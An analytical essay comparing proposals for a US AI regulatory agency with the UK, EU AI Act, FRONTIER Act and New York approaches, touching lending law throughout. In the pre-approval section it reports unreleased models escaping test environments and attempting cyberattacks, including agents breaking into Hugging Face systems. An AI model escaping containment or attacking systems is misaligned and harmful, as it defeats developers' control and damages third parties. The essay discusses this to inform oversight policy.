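Lawyers, company executives and politicians have proposed a US agency for AI or robots since at least 2014. The early proposals relied on advice or incentives, while the latest would let an agency stop a company from training a model.

### What the proposals would do

In *The case for a federal robotics commission* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo proposed the mildest version. A small staff of engineers and lawyers would advise other agencies, legislators and courts on robots and AI, and would direct federal money into research. Calo thought it would be "deeply inadvisable" to create a full enforcement agency so early, but he also called the commission "the kernel of an agency" that could regulate later. In *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, a writer for the libertarian magazine Reason doubted that it would stay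 advisory, which is a reasonable doubt given Calo's own wording.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would test AI products and certify the safe ones, but could not ban the rest. Companies would apply because certification would limit their liability. Suppose a warehouse robot injures a worker. If the agency had certified the robot's software, she would have to prove that somebody was careless. If the agency had not certified it, she could collect all her losses from any company that had made, distributed, sold or operated the software, whether or not anyone was careless. A warehouse owner would therefore hesitate to buy an uncertified robot from a start-up that might go bankrupt.

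Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, went further and proposed an agency that would have to approve the most complex and dangerous algorithms before companies could sell them, as happens with new drugs. For example, the maker of a self-driving car might have to show that it was as safe per mile as a typical car of 2012. The agency could approve the software only for motorways, and penalise anyone who used it elsewhere. Less worrying algorithms would face lighter rules, such as a duty to disclose likely errors. Tutt wanted the agency to have the final say on the safety of algorithms in every kind of product.

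OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023). His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was more cautious, suggesting licensing or registration for the most capable models but not asking for a new agency. Microsoft proposed that same month that existing agencies and courts should deal with uses of AI, while a new agency should license highly capable models and the data centres that run them.

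By May 2025, Altman had lost his enthusiasm and was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has made the most demanding proposal. In September Khanna (2026) called for "a federal agency like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". Later that month he shared a summary of a planned bill, which *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) describes. The agency would license both the training and the release of frontier models, and independent auditors inside each company would report directly to it. Self-improving models would be illegal until federal safeguards existed and the agency had approved the activity. Employees who disabled a kill switch could face criminal penalties.

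### Putting scarce experts in one place

Calo's best example of the need for expertise is the investigation of Toyota cars whose drivers reported sudden acceleration. The federal road-safety agency could not tell whether software was to blame, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in February 2011. Calo argued that regulators could not keep borrowing NASA engineers as more products came to depend on complex code. Tutt thought one agency would attract better people than ten agencies or fifty states could.

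A shortage of AI specialists would favour a single regulator. If the government can hire only 60 and spreads them over 20 agencies, each agency gets three and loses a third of its expertise when one resigns. A single agency with all 60 could have separate teams for language models, computer vision and security.

But those 60 people would know little about mortgages or surgery. Even in the Toyota case, the road-safety agency found a more ordinary problem by itself: floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury blamed the software for one crash anyway, so NASA's investigation had not settled the matter. Calo also describes complaints that the FDA approved surgical robots too quickly because it treated them like ordinary keyhole surgery. A regulator would have needed to understand both robots and operating theatres to see the difference.

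Expertise in AI also goes out of date. Scherer warned in 2016 that specialists in current systems might struggle to judge later ones, and that those who could would earn high salaries elsewhere. The basic design of today's language models dates from 2017, so an agency that had hired the leading experts a year earlier would soon have had to retrain or replace many of them. Some of Scherer's own suggestions are also less useful now. For example, applicants would have had to submit their complete source code, which reveals little about how a language model will behave, because most of its behaviour comes from training.

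The case for pooling is strong for technical work that many regulators need, such as testing a model's security. It gets weaker the more a decision depends on the industry, as when an examiner judges a lender's business reasons for choosing a model.

### Approval before release

Tutt argued that lawsuits and damaged reputations work too slowly for products that fail rarely but badly, or whose harm is hard to trace to anyone. An agency with power to withhold approval can act before harm occurs. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* attributes much of the FDA's strength to this power, because a company that cannot market a drug cannot make money from it.

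To use the power fairly, the agency needs a test that a dangerous product will fail. Drug regulators can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not. Tutt's self-driving car also has an obvious measure, deaths per mile, but even there the test is difficult. If a system has run n times without a serious failure, a rough 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

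American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the Rand Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about 12 years by their estimate, during which the manufacturer would replace the software many times.

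A general-purpose language model can do thousands of different jobs, so it has no unit equivalent to a mile. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a "technical deficit", in which legislatures and regulators have trouble turning legal demands into technical requirements quickly enough. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments solve this.) An agency without good tests might approve almost everything, or it might refuse models on suspicion and then struggle to defend its decisions in court. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns of the first outcome, "check-box certification", which could also distract officials from using the powers they already have.

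The FDA's approach also assumes that the danger begins when a company sells the product. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes unreleased models that escaped from their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. In one case, 700 OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Approval at sale would have come too late to prevent these incidents. Khanna's training licence would come earlier, but the agency would have no finished model to test, so it would have to judge the company's precautions.

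Checking a company's precautions may be easier than judging its model. Inspectors can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, whether the company keeps complete logs, and whether its staff can shut a model down. Khanna's agency would set standards for several of these. Scherer suggested in 2016 that testing rules might forbid networked computers, an idea that looks sensible after the Hugging Face attack. Good precautions don't prove that a model is safe, but a regulator can refuse a licence to a company that lacks them without first predicting what its model will do.

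### Whether one agency would be more consistent

Tutt wrote that with several regulators, the same algorithm could face one set of rules in a car and another in a drone, and what one agency learned might never reach the others. Some of those differences are justified, because a mistake that makes a delivery drone land in a field might kill people if a car made it on a motorway. Others are wasteful, such as two agencies requiring different tests for the same security fault.

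Banking provides good evidence that regulators can apply identical rules differently. Many American banks with state charters have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. Each examination ends with a rating from 1, the best, to 5. Because the schedule determines who examines a bank, researchers can compare how the two supervisors treat the same bank without worrying that the tougher one was sent to the weaker banks. In a 2014 study, Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did.

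State examiners also raised ratings more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of working for them later. The state agencies seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

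This supports Tutt's worry about consistency, and the gap would probably be wider between agencies that enforced different statutes. But a single regulator could have been consistently lenient. Under the rotation, a bank that had an easy examination from the state faced a tougher one next time. Without a second regulator, nobody could have measured the leniency. The study is better evidence for giving regulators common standards and enough staff than for abolishing all but one of them.

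### Capture and political pressure

Critics of a single agency worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI companies would have a strong incentive to capture an agency that controlled their most valuable products. Licences can also protect established companies from competition. If getting a licence cost $20 million, the expense would be minor for a company that spends billions on training, but it might deter a small rival. This is a reason for some suspicion when a leading developer asks for licensing, as Altman did in 2023. However, his later change of mind suggests that OpenAI did not see licensing as a simple way to keep rivals out.

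An agency can also become dependent on the companies that fund it. AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work, though that figure fits its drug reviews better than the agency as a whole, where the share is a little under half. The FDA negotiates the fees with industry every five years and reports back on whether it has met its deadlines. Sunstein has raised the possibility of making AI companies fund his proposed commission, but is unsure about it. A compulsory charge set by Congress would be safer than a negotiated one, because companies would have less chance to ask for something in return.

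The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort published a formal argument for separating regulators in 1999. Their model is about a company that knows its costs better than the government does, but the reasoning also fits hidden safety problems:

1. The company profits from keeping certain facts from the government, and a regulator may discover them.
2. The company will reward the regulator for keeping quiet, perhaps with a well-paid job later. It will offer up to what secrecy is worth.
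3. To keep the regulator honest, the government must make reporting the facts at least as rewarding as silence.
4. A regulator with all the evidence can offer the company complete secrecy, so keeping it honest is expensive.
5. A regulator with only part of the evidence can't guarantee secrecy, because another regulator may report the facts. The company will offer it less, so the government can keep it honest for less.

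Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiding a fault is worth $12 million to a developer, and that two tests each have an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it. A single agency that runs both tests will find the fault 75 per cent of the time. Each time it does, the government must pay it $12 million to match what the developer would offer for its silence, so the average cost is $9 million. If two agencies run one test each, and nobody knows the other agency's result when the developer makes its offer, one agency's silence is worth only $6 million to the developer, because half the time the other agency will report the fault. Each agency finds the fault half the time, so the average cost is $3 million per agency, or $6 million in total. With two agencies, the government is just as likely to learn about the fault but pays a third less to keep its regulators honest.

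The saving disappears if the agencies act together, and it is smaller if they rely on the same evidence. A second AI regulator would add little protection if both relied on the developer's own safety report. The theory favours having several regulators with access to the same company. ECOA provides some of this overlap, since a state attorney general can sue a lender that a federal agency has left alone. The theory doesn't favour dividing regulation by industry as such, because a bank examiner and an employment regulator usually oversee different companies and can't expose each other's failures.

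Tutt accepted part of this argument. He quoted another scholar's remark that it is "harder to capture two agencies instead of one", and was willing to let other agencies keep their main responsibilities. But he wanted the new agency to have the final say, because he thought divided authority was more likely to lead to "incoherence and inaction" than concentrated authority was to be captured.

Sunstein modeled his proposal on the CFPB, which he called "remarkably nimble, powerful, scalable, and effective". Its later history raises a problem for his proposal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the President could dismiss its director at will, and by 2025 new leaders were closing most of its open examinations. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise not to dismiss AI commissioners without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. For an American AI agency created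 now, political control is probably a larger risk than industry capture, because a president could change its policy without consulting the industry.

### Acting too late or too early

Narrow laws often follow a scandal, as the video privacy act did, and supporters of an AI agency want rules in place before harm occurs. But an agency may also be slow. Scherer pointed out that federal agencies have to analyse a proposed rule, get it through White House review and consider public comments, so the rule may come after the product has caused harm or become obsolete.

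Early rules can also be wrong. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, which defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used AI in place of a human operator. Critics noticed that this covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to repeal and replace the definition. Calo blamed a lack of expertise. Engineers would probably have caught that mistake, but they would have had more trouble catching mistakes that come from not knowing how a technology will develop.

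Congress can also pass a narrow law before a disaster, if it notices the problem in time. The Brookings essay that praised the law on card fraud gives the Fair Credit Reporting Act as another example. The act also protected credit bureaus from defamation suits, and the industry then grew quickly.

An agency with broad powers would not need a new statute for each problem, but the Supreme Court has made broad powers less dependable. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. The AI Now Institute advises Congress to state explicitly which questions an AI agency may decide. That is good advice, but it would require Congress to foresee those questions, and part of the appeal of an agency was that Congress would not have to.

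### The defence of existing agencies

In his Brookings essay, Mark MacCarthy opposed a federal AI commission because he saw AI as a collection of statistical techniques and thought it made no sense to enforce the same rules for them everywhere. He is a useful critic because he supports strong regulation of technology.

MacCarthy (2023), in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, proposed an agency to regulate social media, search engines, online marketplaces, app stores and advertising technology. It would deal with AI whenever those businesses used it. For example, it could make a social media company assess the risk from AI-generated misinformation and plan how to reduce it. But he did not want it to oversee AI in general or the companies that supply general-purpose models. He stressed that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already applied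 to AI.

MacCarthy also gave a fair account of the opposing case, which he associated with the economist Anton Korinek. On this view, a separate AI agency could handle audits and risk assessments for general-purpose models, which require great technical skill but little knowledge of particular industries, and could share what it learned with other regulators. MacCarthy did not really refute this. He argued that his digital regulator should not have the job, but left open whether another agency should. His objection to regulating AI as such is convincing for hiring or advertising, where the harm depends on the use, but less convincing against an agency limited to the developers of general-purpose models.

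The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any new AI regulator. Its *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports the White House's advice to rely on existing agencies with "subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards. The institute also wants Congress to override burdensome state laws, arguing that fifty conflicting regimes would hold back American companies while China catches up. Tutt also thought that a patchwork of state rules would discourage innovation, but wanted a powerful federal agency.

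R Street's argument is strongest for small companies that sell one product in many states. A start-up with ten employees can't easily follow fifty sets of rules, and a new federal agency would add another. The argument is weakest for frontier developers. R Street expects federal law to override state rules on large AI companies and their models in particular, but doesn't want a new federal body to write replacement rules. Unless Congress gave that job to an existing agency, those developers might face hardly any oversight before something went wrong.

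### Does catastrophic risk change the answer?

ECOA was written for harms that lenders do to individual applicants, often repeat, and can usually remedy with money or a loan. Regulators have many decisions to learn from, and if they take five years to find a biased model, many people will have suffered but the credit system will still be working. An AI system that helped someone start a pandemic, or that escaped its developer's control, could do irreversible damage the first time.

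Liability also works badly for very large harms. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion trains a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It has a financial reason to spend up to $50 million on removing the danger, although spending up to $1 billion would be worthwhile for society. Scherer's plan depends on liability, so it would suit a warehouse robot much better than a frontier model. Khanna's plan would require AI companies to carry extensive liability insurance, which would help, but insurers can also pay only a limited amount.

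In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) noted that governments were increasingly looking to regulate AI as a technology, as well as in particular uses, and that legal scholars had offered them little help. Catastrophic risk is the best reason to regulate the technology, because the danger may come from the model itself, before any lender, hospital or employer has used it.

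The risk of catastrophe is not a good reason to put all AI under one agency. Almost all uses of AI, including loan decisions, have no chance of causing a catastrophe, and routine applications could crowd out the monitoring of a few developers, as they crowded out inspections in Sweden. Congress could also address the danger without a new agency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to have the federal cybersecurity agency write rules on shutting down dangerous models, with fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that disobey an order. Such a narrow law would differ from ECOA mainly by binding developers and letting officials act before most of the damage was done.

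The cost of delay is the main difficulty for any regulator that acts before harm occurs. Suppose that holding back a model for six months would cost the public $20 billion in lost benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 billion ÷ 10 trillion). Nobody can measure a change that small, and people who disagree about the danger will reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. Because the harm would be irreversible, there is a good case for caution, especially for inexpensive precautions such as isolating test environments. Long delays are harder to justify without better evidence.

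An American agency would also have limited reach. It could inspect a laboratory in San Francisco but not one in Beijing, and it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. Khanna's plan asks the administration to seek enforceable international agreements and to use export controls. ECOA never needed such measures, because a foreign lender that did what the law prohibits in its own country did not harm American borrowers.

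## Arrangements that combine sector regulators with a central body

A government can leave most uses of AI to existing regulators and still create a central body for the work they do badly, such as testing frontier models. The central body can be purely advisory, as in the United Kingdom. It can also have authority over frontier developers while sector regulators police how banks, hospitals and employers use the models, as proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress. Alternatively, a legislature can write one AI law for the whole economy and have many authorities enforce it, as the European Union has done.

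| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | Who punishes | Who settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central body advises (UK) | Sector regulators | Sector regulators, while a central institute tests models that developers share | Sector regulators and courts | The regulators, by agreement |
| Central body oversees developers (FRONTIER Act) | A Commerce Department official for developers, sector regulators for uses | Private auditors for developers, sector regulators for users | Attorneys general for developers, sector regulators for users | Mostly the courts |
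| One law, many authorities (EU AI Act) | EU legislators, with industry bodies writing technical standards | National authorities, with a central office for general-purpose models | The same authorities | The European Commission, then the EU courts |

ECOA already resembles the European arrangement on a small scale, since the CFPB writes most of the rules and many bodies enforce them. It has led to few disputes over jurisdiction because it is usually obvious who made a loan. AI products will cause more of these disputes, and the engineered mosquito in Florida shows how long a product can wait when nobody is responsible for settling a dispute.

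### The United Kingdom's reliance on existing regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It did not put the principles into law, so regulators can act on them only through powers they already have. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises lenders, can fine a firm for breaking its rules on the treatment of customers, but not for breaking the fairness principle.

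Several bodies do the central work. A government department watches for risks that cross industries, and in 2024 it had the main regulators publish their plans for AI. The regulators for finance, personal data, competition and communications share expertise through a forum that cannot overrule any of them. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models, but developers give it access voluntarily and it cannot stop a release.

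Suppose a British lender's model refuses far more women than men. The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, so the lender would have to show that the model was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. This is close to the American effects test. A refused woman could sue, or the equality commission could act. She could also complain to the Information Commissioner about her data, and to a free ombudsman about unfair treatment. None of this depends on a definition of AI. For credit cards and car loans, British law also gives her more protection against unintended discrimination than American federal regulators now enforce.

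The regulators' jobs overlap, though. To check its model for ethnic bias, the lender might want to collect data on ethnicity. The financial regulator might welcome the check, but the Information Commissioner decides whether the lender may hold the data. From April 2024 the regulators' forum ran a one-year pilot in which companies could put such questions to all four members and get a joint informal answer. The service was cheap and sensible, but it depended on the four agreeing.

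The main criticism is that British regulators are limited by their existing powers and budgets. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in 2023 that no regulator was fully responsible for large parts of the economy, including recruitment. The government gave regulators £10 million to prepare for AI, which a House of Commons committee called "clearly insufficient" in May 2024. Another Commons committee said in January 2026 that the financial authorities' wait-and-see approach exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. Those authorities are among the country's best-funded regulators, so the approach is unlikely to work better where regulators have less funding.

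The government accepted part of the case for a stronger central body. In July 2024 it promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

### A credit-scoring system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for a list of high-risk uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. National authorities supervise the high-risk uses, and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. If one country restricts a high-risk system and another objects, the Commission normally has six months to decide whether the restriction is justified.

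If a software company sells a German bank a machine-learning model for deciding on personal loans, the model counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act puts any AI system intended to assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores in this category, except systems that detect fraud. This provision covers only the assessment of individuals, whereas ECOA also protects businesses that apply for credit.

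The bank would first have to determine whether the model counts as AI. Under the EU AI Act, an AI system has to infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some long-established methods from this definition, such as logistic regression. A bank could therefore argue that an old scorecard based on regression was exempt, though the guidelines do not bind the courts.

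Most of the duties fall on the software company, which the Act calls the provider. It must manage the model's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for likely biases, write technical documentation, and make sure the system keeps logs and people can oversee it. Before selling the model, the company must assess it against these requirements, with no outside check required, and register it in an EU database.

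The bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the model, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the model. Before first using the model, it must also assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own model has the provider's duties as well.

Under the EU AI Act, a bank that rents a general-purpose language model and turns it into a credit-scoring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The model's developer must give technical information to companies that build on the model. SR 26-2 gives American banks no such right to information.

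The supervisor is normally the national authority that already supervises the bank. It can fine the bank or the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main high-risk duties. For a bank with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will apply to a system already in use on that date only if somebody later changes its design significantly, so a bank that installs a model in November 2027 and makes no such change could avoid them for years.

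| | ECOA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A creditor deals with an applicant | Someone supplies or uses AI to assess a person's creditworthiness |
| Main duties | Do not discriminate, and give reasons for a refusal | Manage risks, check data, keep records and provide human oversight |
| Who has the duties | The creditor | The provider and the lender |
| Check before use | None | The provider's own assessment |
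| Supervisor | Several agencies, mostly by type of lender | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| Start | 1975 | 2 December 2027 |

ECOA forbids credit discrimination but gives examiners few records for detecting it. The AI Act requires such records and allows a provider to use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. But it does not specify how large a gap in approval rates is acceptable. To decide that, a European court would turn to older directives on sex and race discrimination, which cover services such as lending and ban indirect discrimination.

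Even the EU AI Act, the best-known general AI law, relies on narrow laws to define the wrong and to provide much of what a refused credit applicant can demand. The Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, and for credit the data protection rulings and the new consumer credit directive largely do.

#### Criticisms of the Act

Businesses complain that the EU AI Act duplicates rules they already follow. Banks had many such rules before the Act, so they are a fair test of this complaint. In 2025 the European Banking Authority compared the Act with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions, though it expected that supervisors and banks would need to do some work to fit the two together. The complaint is stronger for a small software company that sells credit models and has never had a financial supervisor.

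Consumer and civil rights groups have the opposite worry, that companies mostly check themselves. New York City's hiring law at least requires an independent auditor. A European provider's self-assessment covers how the developer built the model in more depth, but a poor assessment may go unchallenged until a supervisor asks for the file.

The delay itself counts against the arrangement. The technical standards on how companies should comply were late, and many governments were slow to name their supervisors. It was reasonable to postpone duties that nobody could yet explain, but ECOA's ban needed no technical standards, and lenders could obey it within a year.

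The rules for developers have problems too. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which has no warning to pass on to bank supervisors if they don't. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

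### American plans since 2024

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published a report on holding AI companies to account. It recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk AI where appropriate, which left much of the rule-making to each sector. It also recommended more central capacity, including national registers of high-risk uses, harmful incidents and audits, but Congress did not create the registers. They would help with faults that appear in several industries, because an employment regulator could look up what a bank regulator had already found.

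On 20 March 2026, the Trump administration took the sector approach without the central capacity. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) opposed any "new federal rulemaking body" and told Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry standards. It called for national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models, but did not ask Congress to give them authority over developers.

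The framework would also bar states from regulating AI development or penalising a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct with its model. States could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, but they could still enforce general laws against fraud and other harms to consumers.

This last limit favours laws like ECOA over laws about AI. A state ban on lending policies with a disparate impact would probably survive, because it applies to loan officers and models alike. New York City's audit requirement for hiring software would be less likely to survive, since an employer that uses no software may lawfully choose staff without an audit. The same goes for Colorado's rule that banks must show customers the data AI used to refuse them. The limit on penalising developers is harder to defend, because without a federal rule, a developer could ignore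 obvious misuse of its model with little legal risk.

In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call. That month the government also imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to another model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive. The lack of an AI regulator did not keep the government out of their decisions, and it left the companies unsure which officials would intervene next and on what grounds.

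In July officials considered a more regular system, an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan. The model was Finra, which oversees brokerage firms. Finra is a non-government body funded by its members, but it gets its authority from the commission. The officials had not decided how to fund the AI regulator or what tests it would carry out.

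Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that week, in which independent technical experts would review models with industry funding. That funding could pay for staff and computing power that a government agency might struggle to afford, but it would also make the reviewers dependent on a few companies. Finra has thousands of member firms, so it can withstand opposition from any one of them, but a body with perhaps a dozen members would find that much harder.

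#### The September accord

The administration began with a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies and President Trump signed on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

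The accord is quick to set up, and it covers developers without changing ECOA or any other law on how a technology is used. But no statute sets a penalty for breaking it. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, as it did with GoodRx, but a company could avoid that by withdrawing its promise before breaking it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have the most developed plan for a central overseer. In June they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft focused on frontier developers and did not directly cover most companies that use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

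The draft gave the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that works on AI testing and standards. According to LawAI, CAISI would have received $100 million a year and run the reporting and auditing systems. Later that month, a House committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

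The sponsors then took the section on frontier developers and made it a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the July version. The duties grow with the size of the developer, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
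| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly independent audit, and report catastrophic risks |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

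A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the organisations that assess the largest developers. The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who chose to take part could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary would need new findings to renew a final order. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and then in a federal court in Washington.

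No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that this includes the President. The rule would settle one kind of conflict in advance, and it seems aimed at the kind of improvised intervention that companies complained about in June. An agency could still act on other grounds, such as export control. The rule conflicts with the kill-switch bill that Roll Call reported on the same day, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar emergency power.

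#### Weaknesses in the July version

The bill's safety standard is oddly generous. The licensed organisation would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $50 billion and had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass, even if a precaution costing $100 million would halve the danger. The effects test in lending was stricter, because it also depended on whether a less harmful alternative was available.

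Developers would also choose and pay the organisations that assess them. The bill tries to limit this conflict of interest by licensing assessors, banning misleading reports, and having GAO review the assessors' independence every year. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. These safeguards are sensible, but an assessor with only a few possible clients would hesitate to report one of them.

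A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the Act creates the new office in a single line of its definitions, although the Under Secretary would have to complete the main rules within 180 days. An office that starts with no staff would probably have to borrow some from CAISI or rely on the companies for drafts of the rules.

The hardest argument is over the bill's limit on states, which would stop them from putting new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Transformer reports a common complaint that the state laws would lose their force before the federal system existed. Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, adds that the limit does not depend on the federal duties,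 so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, neither level of government could require disclosure. Congress could fix this by making the limit apply only while the federal rules are in force.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI criticised the Act for lacking any route for whistleblowers. The omission is surprising because the June draft had strong whistleblower protections, and an office that depends on developers' own reports clearly needs insiders who will correct them.

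Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

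### New York's office for frontier developers

New York has already passed a law that would create a state-level central overseer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier AI developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and publish an annual report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

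*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. New York's law fits that pattern, since the leading developers were already publishing safety plans. But those plans were voluntary, and a developer that quietly dropped its plan would now have to answer to a prosecutor.

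Placing the office in the Department of Financial Services may matter more than the duties it was given, because the department also supervises state-chartered banks and insurers. If its bank examiners found the same fault in several lenders' language models, they could take it to colleagues who deal with the developer. No federal agency can currently do this. But the office's duties concern severe harms, and the FRONTIER Act would take away much of its work before anyone had learned whether combining these roles was useful.

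### What would fall between developers and users

Under all these plans, ECOA would still govern lending. The White House wants existing regulators to oversee uses of AI, and the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves general laws and state rules on how people use AI. A lender would therefore have the same duties whether or not Congress created a regulator for developers. Enforcement would also remain as weak, because an official responsible for catastrophic risks would not reopen the CFPB's closed examinations or restore the effects test.

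The largest gap concerns ordinary harms that start in the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic only if it could lead to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Suppose a popular language model rates loan applicants slightly lower when they write in a style common among Hispanic borrowers, and 500 lenders use it. A million people might pay more for credit or be refused it, but nobody would die, no property would be damaged, and the harm would come from a million separate decisions. The Under Secretary would have no clear authority over it, and bank regulators would have to press the 500 lenders one by one.

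The Under Secretary would also have no clear authority over hidden instructions in loan applications, or over a model that criminals use for many thefts of a few million dollars each. The thefts are crimes, but the bill would not require the developer to try to prevent them.

The American plans also leave a gap in their coverage of companies between the developer and the user. A firm that builds hiring or lending software on someone else's model usually hasn't trained a frontier model itself, and it may not be an employer or a creditor. The EU AI Act handles this better than any of the American plans, because it makes such a firm the provider of a high-risk system, with most of the duties.

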